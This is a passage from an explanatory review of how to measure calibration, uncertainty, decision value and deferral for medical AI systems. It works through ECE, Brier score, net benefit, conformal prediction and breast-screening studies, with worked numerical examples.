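where nₖ is the number of patients in the group, N the total, pₖ the group's average score and oₖ its observed frequency. In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.053. On average, then, a patient's score is 5.3 percentage points away from the observed frequency in her group.

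The ECE of 0.053 mostly reflects patients whom nobody was going to treat. The 50 patients with a score of 90% contribute only 0.015 to it because they are 5% of the sample. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so 0.053 could equally come from scores that are too low. A manufacturer could still quote the figure truthfully, and it would sound reassuring.

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group:

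MCE = max |pₖ − oₖ|.

Here it is 0.30, which is much closer to what matters for treatment, but a single tiny group can determine it. In a group of five patients with a score of 50%, the observed frequency can be 40% or 60% but not 50%, so the gap is at least 10 points however good the system is.

Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, use a compromise that gives every group equal weight. In the example, this average calibration error is (0.01 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.17. They study segmentation, in which software outlines an organ or tumour by scoring every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) of a scan. Equal weighting suits this task because the uncertain voxels are few and tend to lie at tissue boundaries, where the outline matters most. But it also gives small groups, whose frequencies are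 the least reliable, as much influence as large ones.

The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) replaces groups with the smooth curve:

ICI = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − o(pᵢ)|,

where pᵢ is the score of patient i and o(pᵢ) is the height of the curve at that score. Any curve that passes through the three points in the example gives an ICI of 0.053, the same as the ECE. The reading is the same too, and so is the missing direction. ICI avoids the choice of groups but depends on how flexible a curve the researcher fits.

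### Why ECE changes when calibration does not

ECE can change greatly depending on how the researcher groups patients into bins. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 10% and 20 of them have the disease, while another 100 have a score of 20% and 10 of them have it. With a separate bin for each score, ECE is 0.10. With one bin for everyone, the average score and the observed frequency are both 15%, so ECE is zero. In the three-score example, merging bins doesn't change ECE because all the errors are in the same direction and can't cancel. But merging everyone into one bin would still reduce the maximum error from 0.30 to 0.053.

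Papers on medical images use different numbers of bins to calculate ECE. *TwinTrack* (Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues, 2026) used 50 equal-width bins for pancreatic tumours on CT, while *Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026) used 20 bins for brain tumours on MRI. The two papers' ECEs would therefore not be directly comparable even if their tasks were the same.

Small samples push ECE up. Observed frequencies vary by chance, and because ECE is computed from the absolute size of each gap between predicted and observed frequency, chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, in which about 30% had the disease. They used the true probabilities as the patients' scores, so calibration was perfect, but ECE still averaged 0.033 and ICI averaged 0.021. If a manufacturer reports an ECE of 0.03 from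 a similar study, its system may be perfectly calibrated or slightly miscalibrated.

For a calibrated group of n patients with score p, the average gap due to chance is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Applied to the three groups in the example, this gives an ECE of about 0.011 from chance alone, so most of the 0.053 is real miscalibration. With 100 patients in the same proportions, chance alone would give about 0.036.

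The same upward bias appears in a real dataset that Van Calster and colleagues analyse. After they recalibrated a model for ovarian cancer, its ECE was 0.017, which is below its own 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.050. They obtained the interval by repeatedly resampling the patients, and resampling adds noise that ECE counts as miscalibration.

ECE is lower when the disease is rare. Adding 9,000 healthy people to the worked example, each with a score of 0.1%, reduces ECE from 0.053 to about 0.006, although the original 1,000 patients have the same scores and diagnoses.

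This effect is extreme in segmentation because nearly all of a scan is background. Kirscher and colleagues recalibrated their tumour scores and got a plot much closer to the diagonal, but ECE only fell from 0.0156 to 0.0147. They attribute the small change to the heavily filled bin near zero, which consists mostly of easy background voxels.

Leaving out the background also distorts ECE. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 98.5% of voxels scored below 0.05, so they calculated ECE only on voxels that scored above 0.1 or belonged to the tumour. Every remaining voxel that scored below 0.1 is therefore a tumour voxel, which makes the observed frequency there 100% regardless of the model, at least 90 percentage points above the score.

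This casts doubt on their most striking figure, an ECE of 0.915 for one model on one part of the tumour. They also report that about 40% of voxels were tumour at every score between 0.1 and 0.9, which limits the gap in that range to about 50 points. The selection rule may explain some of the difference. But the model's outline also overlapped the true one fairly well (a Dice score of 0.714, where 1 is a perfect match). That is hard to reconcile with so many missed voxels, so the plot is better evidence of a problem than the ECE of 0.915.

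### Too high overall, or too spread out

The observed-to-expected ratio (O:E) compares totals:

O:E = number with the disease / sum of all scores.

In the example, the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 92 / 145 = 0.63, so the disease was 37% less common than predicted. A ratio above 1 means scores are too low overall. This is the easiest measure to explain to a clinician, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. The 200 patients with scores of 10% and 20% had an O:E ratio of exactly 1, although both scores were wrong.

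The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error on the log-odds scale. It is the constant α in

log-odds of disease = α + log-odds of the score.

In the example, α is about −0.82, so multiplying everyone's odds by 0.44 would correct the total but not the individual scores. The 5% score would become 2.3%, which is further from the observed 4%.

The calibration slope β shows why. It comes from a similar equation, with a free multiplier on the score:

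log-odds of disease = α + β × log-odds of the score.

In the example, the slope is about 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.82, so the scores are too extreme. A slope above 1 would mean they were too close together. If lower prevalence were the only problem, and the scores within the sick and healthy groups were distributed as before, the slope would be close to 1, so adjusting for prevalence alone would not fix this system. Applying the slope together with its own intercept (−1.12) would change the three scores to 4.0%, 19.8% and 60.3%, close to the observed frequencies.

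That repair works so well because the errors happen to lie almost exactly on a straight line. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 establish only weak calibration, so they can also occur when the errors follow a curve. The direction of the slope is easy to mix up. A supplementary table in the preprint by Van Calster and colleagues has it backwards, though their main text is correct.

Their case study shows the opposite error. The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose an operation. Researchers tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. Its scores implied only about 353 cancers, giving an O:E of 1.23 and an intercept of 0.81. The slope was 0.93, with an interval that included 1, so the spread of the scores was about right. The scores were too low overall, even though the AUROC was 0.91.

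### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome yᵢ is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Zero is perfect, and the example gives 0.0773. When all the patients in a group have the same score, the total splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and observed frequency, so lower is better despite the name. It is 0.0106 here, nearly all from the two smaller groups. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies lie from the overall 9.2%, so higher is better. It is 0.0168. Uncertainty is prevalence × (1 − prevalence), or 0.0835, and no system can change it. Perfect recalibration would reduce reliability to zero and lower the Brier score to 0.0667. Lowering the score further would require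 separating sick and healthy patients better.

The Brier score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends heavily on prevalence. A program that gave all 1,000 patients a score of 9.2%, which is the prevalence in the example, would have a Brier score of 0.0835. At a prevalence of 1%, an equally useless program would get 0.0099, which looks excellent. The scaled Brier score corrects for this by dividing the Brier score by the useless program's score and subtracting the result from 1. The example gets 0.07 on this scale, and would get 0.20 after perfect recalibration.

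The measure is good for comparing two systems on the same patients. It is strictly proper, which means that the true probabilities score better on average than any others. Readers can't tell whether a poor score comes from miscalibration or weak discrimination unless the researcher also reports those two components separately.

### Two tests that disagree

Some papers report a significance test of calibration. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic compares the observed number of patients with the disease in each group, Oₖ, with the expected number, Eₖ:

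H = Σ (Oₖ − Eₖ)² / (nₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)).

The three groups contribute 1.7, 25 and 50, which add up to 76.7. For three groups of patients whose data were not used to build the system, any total above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level, so this is very strong evidence of miscalibration.

But the result depends heavily on sample size. With the same frequencies in 100 patients, the statistic would be 7.7, just below the 7.8 needed for significance, though that threshold is only approximate with groups that small. In a million patients with a score of 10%, an observed frequency of 10.2% would give a statistic of 44, although the difference would not affect anyone's treatment. The statistic also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated.

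Spiegelhalter's Z needs no groups. It compares the actual Brier score with the one that calibrated scores would produce on average:

Z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √( Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ).

Values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. The example gives −0.20 (p = 0.84), so the test does not detect that the system reports a 90% chance of disease for patients whose actual chance is 60%.

This happens because the factor (1 − 2p) changes sign at 50%. When scores are too high, fewer patients have the disease than expected, which makes the Brier score better than expected for scores below 50% and worse than expected for scores above 50%. In the numerator of Z, the three groups contribute −7.2, −6.0 and +12.0, which nearly cancel. A non-significant Z is therefore weak evidence of calibration when a system overestimates risk across the whole range, which is common when a disease is rarer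 than it was in the training data.

### When the diagnoses are wrong or missing

All these measures treat the recorded diagnosis as the truth. But patients with low scores often never have the confirming test, because nobody saw a reason to order it. Suppose 32 of the 800 patients with a score of 5% have the disease, a true frequency of 4%. Doctors test only the 200 patients with the most worrying symptoms, who include 24 of the 32 with the disease. Researchers who leave out the untested patients will find a frequency of 24 in 200, or 12%, and conclude that a score of 5% is far too low. If they count untested patients as healthy, they will find 24 in 800, or 3%.

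A study can avoid this by testing everyone, or by testing a random sample of the low-scoring patients and weighting the results to represent the rest. It can also follow all patients long enough for missed disease to show up. At the least, a paper should state how many patients lacked a confirmed diagnosis and how the researchers counted them.

Random errors in the labels pull observed frequencies towards the middle. If 5% of labels are wrong in each direction, a perfectly calibrated system will look overconfident, because the observed frequency will be 5.9% for cases it scores at 1% and 94.1% for cases it scores at 99%.

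Standards for establishing the diagnosis vary between studies. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) graded how studies of AI for lung complications around surgery determined outcomes. It put 39 of 63 entries in the top grade, which includes clinical review of each case, confirmation by imaging and objective measurements. The lowest grade covers outcomes that were poorly defined or taken from unvalidated billing codes.

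Sometimes there is no single right answer to record. Suppose two radiologists read 100 scans that the AI scored at 60%, and one finds disease in 70 of them while the other finds it in 50. The score is 10 points too low by the first radiologist's readings and 10 points too high by the second's, but it matches their average.

Kirscher and colleagues tested this with pancreatic tumours, whose edges are often unclear on CT. Five experts outlined the tumour on each of 40 scans, and the team used these outlines to recalibrate a fixed model's scores. On 64 other scans, ECE fell from 0.0156 to 0.0147 when the team had recalibrated to the share of experts who marked each voxel as tumour, but rose to 0.0209 when they had used one expert's outlines. Averaging separate corrections for the five experts also gave 0.0209, which is surprising because the average of five corrections should usually be close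 to a single correction to the experts' average.

Changing the label also changes what the score means. After this recalibration, a score of 60% means that about three in five experts would mark the voxel as tumour. This is useful for an ambiguous scan, but it doesn't mean there is a 60% chance of finding cancer under a microscope, because the experts can all be wrong.

### FDA's Calzone package

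Calzone is a Python software library that performs many of these calculations. FDA lists it in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, and its developers described it in the *Journal of Open Source Software* in October 2025. The user supplies scores and true diagnoses, and Calzone returns calibration measures with confidence intervals.

Calzone's measures include ECE, maximum calibration error, ICI, the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, Spiegelhalter's Z and a test of the calibration intercept and slope. The library also adjusts for prevalence and draws reliability diagrams with bins that the user can change. For the worked example, its output would include an alarming Hosmer–Lemeshow result and a reassuring Z. Readers of a Calzone report should therefore ask for all of it, because a manufacturer could otherwise pick the measure that looks best.

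The developers tested the package on simulated data, both calibrated and deliberately miscalibrated. They checked that the numbers were correct and that the significance tests gave false alarms and missed miscalibration at about the expected rates. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but it isn't evidence about any particular device.

Besides the need for representative patients, FDA warns that incorrect labels can make the results misleading. It also warns that the developers haven't tested Calzone with every combination of versions of the software it relies on. The catalogue entry sets no passing threshold for any measure, so the user must decide whether an ECE of 0.053 is acceptable. The entry also lists no measure of whether using the scores improves decisions.

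### From calibration to decisions

The earlier calculation for a doctor who treats at a 20% risk used the idea behind net benefit, which weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones. For a treatment threshold t, with TP for patients treated correctly and FP for those treated unnecessarily,

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

The last factor is the weight given to an unnecessary treatment, which was ¼ in that calculation and is ½ at a threshold of one third. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The system is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating nobody and treating everybody.

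In the worked example, a doctor with a threshold of one third treats the 200 patients who have scores of 40% or 90%. Of these, 60 have the disease and 140 don't, so the net benefit is 0.060 − 0.140 × ½ = −0.010, and she would do better without the system. Recalibrating the scores to 4%, 20% and 60% would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but she would then treat only the 50 with the highest scores, and the net benefit would be 0.030 − 0.020 × ½ = 0.020.

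| Treatment threshold | Net benefit, original scores | Net benefit, recalibrated scores | Net benefit, treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.044 | −0.009 |
| 33% | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.362 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.816 |
| 80% | −0.050 | 0 | −3.540 |

Miscalibration makes no difference at thresholds of 10% or 50%, because the same patients are above the threshold before and after recalibration. It does harm at 33% and 80%, where the original scores lead the doctor to treat patients whose recalibrated scores are below her threshold. Whether an ECE of 0.053 matters therefore depends on the decision the score is used for. Scores can also have a good net benefit at one threshold without being calibrated.

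Doctors and patients differ in the threshold they would choose, so researchers plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40% for more extensive surgery, and the model had a higher net benefit than both alternatives throughout that range. At 10%, its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating extensively on all 894 women. An unnecessary extensive operation counts one ninth as much as a correctly treated cancer at this threshold, so the difference is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women, with no change in the number of cancers treated correctly.

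ADNEX also shows why accuracy is a poor guide here. Its scores had been too low, and recalibration raised them, so more women passed the 10% threshold. The model then missed fewer cancers but flagged many more benign tumours, and the share of women it classified correctly fell from 79% to 69%. Net benefit stayed at 0.44. Accuracy treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, while a 10% threshold implies that missing the cancer is nine times as bad.

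Net benefit is also limited because it depends on the same diagnoses as every other measure and assumes that doctors follow the score. A positive value from past records shows that the system could improve decisions, but it doesn't show whether patients did better.

### What experts recommend and what papers report

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures of performance for systems that predict a yes-or-no outcome. The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). It recommends reporting four things as essential:

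- the AUROC;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease.

The more detailed preprint classes ECE, ICI, O:E, the intercept and the slope as acceptable but not essential. Its objection to ECE and ICI is that they conceal the nature and direction of the errors. It strongly recommends a smoothed plot with confidence intervals when researchers test a system on patients from a new place or period. For patients from the same population as the training data, O:E and the slope can be enough. This advice applies to a single probability of a single condition. The preprint explicitly leaves open what to do for tasks such as lesion detection, where nobody can clearly define a "true negative".

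TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on prediction models, gives similar guidance. Its glossary, which *Interpretable machine learning analysis of the impact of tranexamic acid* reproduces, defines calibration as agreement between observed outcomes and the model's estimates. The glossary describes a plot with a smoothed curve, based on individual patients, as the best way to assess calibration. That study's own checklist has a "Yes" beside the definition, which doesn't show whether the model's estimates were accurate.

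Papers on diagnostic accuracy have a separate standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the minimum they should report. It has 40 items, 14 of them new for AI and four modified, according to a checklist in the study protocol *AUDIT-AI*. Accuracy studies typically report sensitivity and specificity, and a system can do well on both without giving any probability. Compliance with STARD-AI is therefore not a reason to believe the confidence percentage a system displays.

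Most papers fall well short of the recommendations. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI for predicting sepsis and other complications after abdominal surgery. Nine (20%) reported an explicit calibration analysis, seven reported a decision curve or net benefit, and none tested prospectively whether using the model improved patients' outcomes. The calibration rate is close to the 16% that Yapıcı confirmed in research on joint replacement. Both reviews are about surgery, and neither gives a rate for diagnostic AI. Lee and colleagues found that only 9 of 59 publications had tested a model at a separate institution, where calibration is most likely to fail.

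### A minimum set of evidence

The following list is a synthesis, and no single guideline contains it. It combines the core set from Van Calster and colleagues with the data requirements that FDA gives for Calzone and the problems with bins and labels in the imaging studies. A hospital or other reader could ask a manufacturer for:

1. A statement of what the score is a probability of: a named disease, the correctness of the system's answer, or agreement among experts.
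2. The number of patients in the test, the number with the disease, and where and when the hospital saw them. The worked example, with 92 patients who have the disease, would fall just short of the minimum of 100 mentioned earlier.
3. The reference standard, the number of patients who didn't receive it and how the researchers counted them. If human readers set the standard, the manufacturer should also report how often they disagreed.
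4. A smoothed calibration plot with confidence intervals and a display of how many patients have each score, repeated for important groups of patients.
5. O:E and the calibration slope, with intervals.
6. The observed frequency of disease among patients above the threshold for treatment, with the number of patients behind it. In the worked example, this would expose the 60% behind the score of 90%.
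7. The AUROC, with the distribution of scores for patients with and without the disease.
8. Net benefit across the thresholds that clinicians would actually use, compared with treating everyone and treating no one.
9. For any ECE, the number and type of bins, any cases left out, and the value that a perfectly calibrated system would get by chance in a sample of that size.

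## Uncertainty about a single patient, and when the system should defer

Calibration is a property of groups, and a doctor could object that she has one patient to treat. Knowing that 70 of every 100 patients with the same score have the disease doesn't tell her whether this patient has it.

### One patient, many groups

Part of this objection applies to every probability in medicine. Survival rates and surgical success rates also describe groups, and doctors still make better decisions with them than without.

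Every patient belongs to many groups, and the disease is more common in some than in others. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In Geneva, a flag from the Aidoc software was right more often in patients with a suspected bleed than in patients with a suspected blocked artery. Suppose the software flags the scan of an 84-year-old with a suspected blocked artery who takes a blood thinner and moved during the scan. Each extra detail defines a smaller group with its own rate of correct flags. Once the group contains only this patient, there is no rate to calculate, and no statistical rule determines when to stop adding details before that point.

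A sensible choice in practice is the narrowest group with enough cases for a firm estimate. Methods that estimate uncertainty for a single case still depend on groups, but they help define them by separating cases where the software's answer is stable from cases where it isn't. Testing such a method still requires counting the software's mistakes, because the method is useful only if the software is wrong more often in the cases it marks as uncertain.

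### Unclear cases and gaps in the training data

A prediction can be uncertain because the case itself is unclear, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a faint bright spot on a head CT may be blood or calcium, and a network with ten times as much training might still be unable to distinguish the two. A prediction can also be uncertain because the training data contained few similar cases, as when a hospital runs a child's scan through software trained on adults. More training data would reduce this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty. An unclear scan may call for a different test, while a gap in the training data is a reason to rely on a clinician who has seen such patients.

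Sometimes the ambiguity comes from how a label is defined. In *Predicting Response to Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy in Ovarian Cancer from CT Baseline*, Pastori, Fati and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from a CT scan whether chemotherapy would shrink a patient's tumours. They counted a patient as a responder if the tumours shrank by at least 30%. Among the predictions for 54 test patients, many of the correct but low-confidence ones were for patients close to that cut-off. Patients whose tumours shrink by 29% and 31% get opposite labels despite having almost the same outcome, so low confidence was appropriate.

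With several predictions for the same scan, it is possible to estimate how much uncertainty is of each kind. The usual measure is entropy, which is 0 for a probability of 0% or 100% and 1 for a probability of 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Wong and colleagues used this approach in their study of brain tumours. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average of the separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two figures estimates the epistemic part. Two invented scans, each with predictions from two networks, show how it works:

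| Predictions | Average prediction | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% and 5% | 50% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

A screen that displayed only the two networks' average would show 50% for both scans. On one scan, both networks give even odds. On the other, they give nearly certain but opposite answers, which suggests that the training data didn't settle the question.

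### Getting several predictions for one scan

Developers build a deep ensemble by training the same network design several times from different random settings. The resulting networks usually agree on familiar cases and are more likely to differ on unfamiliar ones. The drawback is that five networks take about five times as much computing to train and run as one.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step so that it doesn't come to depend on any one part. Developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the network on the same scan many times, and measure how much the answers vary. Wong and colleagues ran each scan 20 times through two networks, one trained with dropout and one that had dropout added after training. In both, the outlines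 were about as accurate as before, with Dice scores changing by less than 0.01.

Test-time augmentation changes the scan instead of the network. The software analyses several slightly altered copies of the scan, such as ones that are mirrored, tilted by a few degrees or made a little brighter. If tilting a scan by three degrees lowers the predicted chance of a bleed from 80% to 30%, the prediction depends on something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

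### Confident and wrong

Each of these methods measures how much a prediction varies, not whether it is correct. If the training scans include almost no chronic bleeds, five networks trained on them may all miss the same chronic bleed and agree completely.

The brain tumour study shows that an uncertainty estimate can pass a general test and still fail where it matters. Wong and colleagues tested two networks on MRI scans from 126 patients. In both networks, a randomly chosen wrongly labelled voxel had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 98% of the time.

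The results were very different for enhancing tumour, the part that lights up after an injection of contrast agent and that doctors use to judge whether treatment is working. One network outlined it well, with a Dice score of 0.918, and its entropy there averaged 0.336. The other network's Dice score was only 0.714, but its entropy averaged 0.054. Its entropy was near zero even in patients where its error exceeded 40%, so a doctor could not have used it to identify the bad outlines. This did not show up in the general test because that test pooled voxels from the whole scan, of which enhancing tumour is only a small part.

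In the same study, Wong and colleagues ranked patients by the better-behaved network's uncertainty about the whole tumour. The median Dice score was 0.925 in the least uncertain quarter of patients and 0.835 in the most uncertain quarter. A hospital with time to check only some outlines would do well to start with the most uncertain ones, provided it had first tested the uncertainty estimate on the part of the tumour it cares about.

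Pastori and colleagues also found predictions that were confident but wrong, and closeness to the 30% cut-off could not explain all of them. They suggest reviewing these cases for systematic causes such as noisy scans. Such a review is possible only after the outcome is known, so it can help improve the next version of a system but can't be used to flag a wrong prediction for the current patient.

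### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Penso argues that this suits medical imaging because a human makes the final decision, and a short list leaves fewer diagnoses to consider.

Suppose a hospital has a program that gives a probability for each of several skin conditions, and wants sets that include the right condition for at least 90% of patients. The simplest version works like this:

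1. The hospital collects cases with known diagnoses that the developers didn't use for training, say 99 of them.
2. For each case, it calculates a score of 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct diagnosis. If the correct diagnosis got 70%, the score is 0.30.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold. In general, for n cases and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose it is 0.85.
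4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

The set of possible diagnoses is longer when the system is less certain. For a patient with a 70% chance of a harmless mole and a 20% chance of melanoma, the set would include both diagnoses. For a patient with a 97% chance of a harmless mole, it would include only the mole.

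The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her score is equally likely to fall in any position among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. This holds however poor the program's probabilities are, although a poor program will need longer sets to achieve it. In symbols,

P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

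Penso notes that the method assumes only that the cases are independent samples from the same distribution. The guarantee may therefore not hold at a hospital with different scanners or patients.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all patients. For example, 950 of 1,000 patients might have a common condition and 50 a rare one.

| | Patients | Sets that contain the true diagnosis | Coverage |
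|---|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Rare condition | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The program's sets contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients overall, as guaranteed, but omit it almost half the time for patients with the rare condition. The guarantee also does not apply separately to short sets, even though doctors are most likely to act on a single diagnosis. If 500 patients get a single diagnosis that is right 84% of the time, and the other 500 get a longer set that contains the right diagnosis 96% of the time, overall coverage is still 90%.

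One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each condition, using only cases that had it. This gives each condition its own guarantee, but rare conditions have few cases. With a threshold based on 50 cases, the true coverage will typically be between 81% and 97%. With 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

Wrong labels cause a different problem: they make the sets longer than necessary. Suppose a fifth of the recorded diagnoses are wrong. Sets that always contained the true diagnosis, and never the wrong one on record, would match only 80% of the records. To reach 90%, the threshold has to loosen until the sets also include at least half of the wrong diagnoses. Penso develops versions of conformal prediction that estimate the label noise and correct for it.

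### Monitoring a closed product from outside

Hospitals can't readily use deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout on most software they buy, because these methods need access to the network itself or to its training data. Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model (Fang et al., *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025) needs only the scan and the product's yes-or-no answer. It checks how many of five separately trained networks agree with that answer.

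Each of the five networks has a different architecture. If the product flags a bleed and only one of them agrees, agreement is 20%. The level of agreement indicates whether the radiologist should have more, about the same or less confidence in the result. When agreement is low, she might look again or ask a colleague.

In the team's tests, warnings about low agreement were worthwhile on flagged scans at every prevalence of bleeds. On cleared scans, they helped modestly where bleeds were common but often did more harm than good where bleeds were rare.

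A rough calculation shows why. Take software with the sensitivity and specificity measured in Würzburg, and assume a monitor that warns about half of the software's errors and, by mistake, about 5% of its correct results. These two rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. For every 10,000 scans:

| Prevalence | Software result | Errors with a warning | Correct results with a warning |
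|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | Bleed | 171 | 50 |
| 10.6% | No bleed | 34 | 430 |
| 2% | Bleed | 187 | 9 |
| 2% | No bleed | 6 | 471 |

When bleeds are rare, most flagged scans are false alarms, so a warning on a flagged scan is usually justified. Nearly all cleared scans are correctly cleared, so even a low rate of false warnings on them adds up to many. At 2% prevalence, radiologists would recheck more than 70 correctly cleared scans for each missed bleed that a warning caught. Fang and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to set the warning threshold for their own patients. One option is to require much stronger disagreement before warning about a cleared scan.

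The monitor's mistakes mostly involved very faint bleeds and features that look like bleeds, which radiologists also find hard. This limits its value, since it is least reliable where radiologists most need help. Its accuracy also differed by gender, age and race. Fang and colleagues suspect that some groups were too rare in the training data, or that the training and test patients differed. Until someone corrects this, 80% agreement may mean a different risk of error for different groups.

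The monitor also takes work to build, because each new use, such as finding lung clots, needs its own labelled scans and its own set of networks. The amount of data may be manageable, since performance began to level off after the team had used about a quarter of their training set. Adding networks also improved performance, and the team recommends four or five.

### Answering only some of the cases

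In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off, and defers the other cases to a clinician. Two numbers describe the result:

- Share answered = cases answered / all cases
- Selective error = wrong answers / cases answered

Raising the cut-off usually lowers both. The following invented figures are for a system that makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases when it answers all of them:

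| Confidence cut-off | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| 70% | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 90% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% |

The risk–coverage curve plots the selective error against the share of cases answered, for every possible confidence cut-off. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 6%, the overall error rate. Its shape depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, not on calibration.

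The curve doesn't show what happens to the deferred cases. With a cut-off of 90%, the system defers 400 cases, on which it would have made 54 errors. If clinicians make 40 errors on those cases, the total falls from 60 to 46, but if they make 60, it rises to 66. Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too, so a study of deferral has to measure clinicians' accuracy on the deferred cases rather than assume it matches their usual accuracy.

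Error rates are also a poor measure of performance in cancer screening. If 7 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, a program that calls every mammogram normal misses every cancer but has an error rate of only 0.7%. Studies of deferral in screening therefore report how many cancers were found and how many women were recalled for more tests.

### Deferral in breast screening

Screening programmes in many countries have two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all the women are healthy. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues simulated a way to save some of that work in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Their AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. It labels the examination normal if the score is below a lower threshold and suspicious if the score is above an upper one. For scores in between, the radiologist decides without seeing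 any AI result.

The team tested this on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data. They weighted the results to match a real screening population.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly tagged as normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Deferral, more examinations tagged normal | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
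| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, fewer tagged normal and more alerts | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI did worse than a radiologist when it had to answer every case, but in the main setting the AI and radiologist together did better than either alone. The other two settings show that a screening programme would have to weigh finding more cancers against raising more false alarms and saving less work.

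These figures depend on some favourable assumptions. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result, right or wrong. The test data also contained only cancers that screening had found, so the study couldn't test whether the AI would catch cancers that both radiologists had overlooked. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the AI, funded the study.

A later version of the product went into routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged examinations it scored as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI score was very high, a "safety net" alert appeared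 and marked the suspicious area. The software gave no result for the examinations in between, which made up about 39% of those in the AI group.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 safety-net alerts, and 204 of the women flagged in these cases had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers radiologists would otherwise have missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them.

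The adjustment matters a great deal because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. Before adjustment, the AI group had more cancers detected per 1,000 examinations than the comparison group (6.4 vs 6.0) and also more recalls (44.5 vs 38.4), so the claim that recalls did not increase depends entirely on the statistical model. A check with a made-up intervention, which should have had no effect, gave a difference of 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

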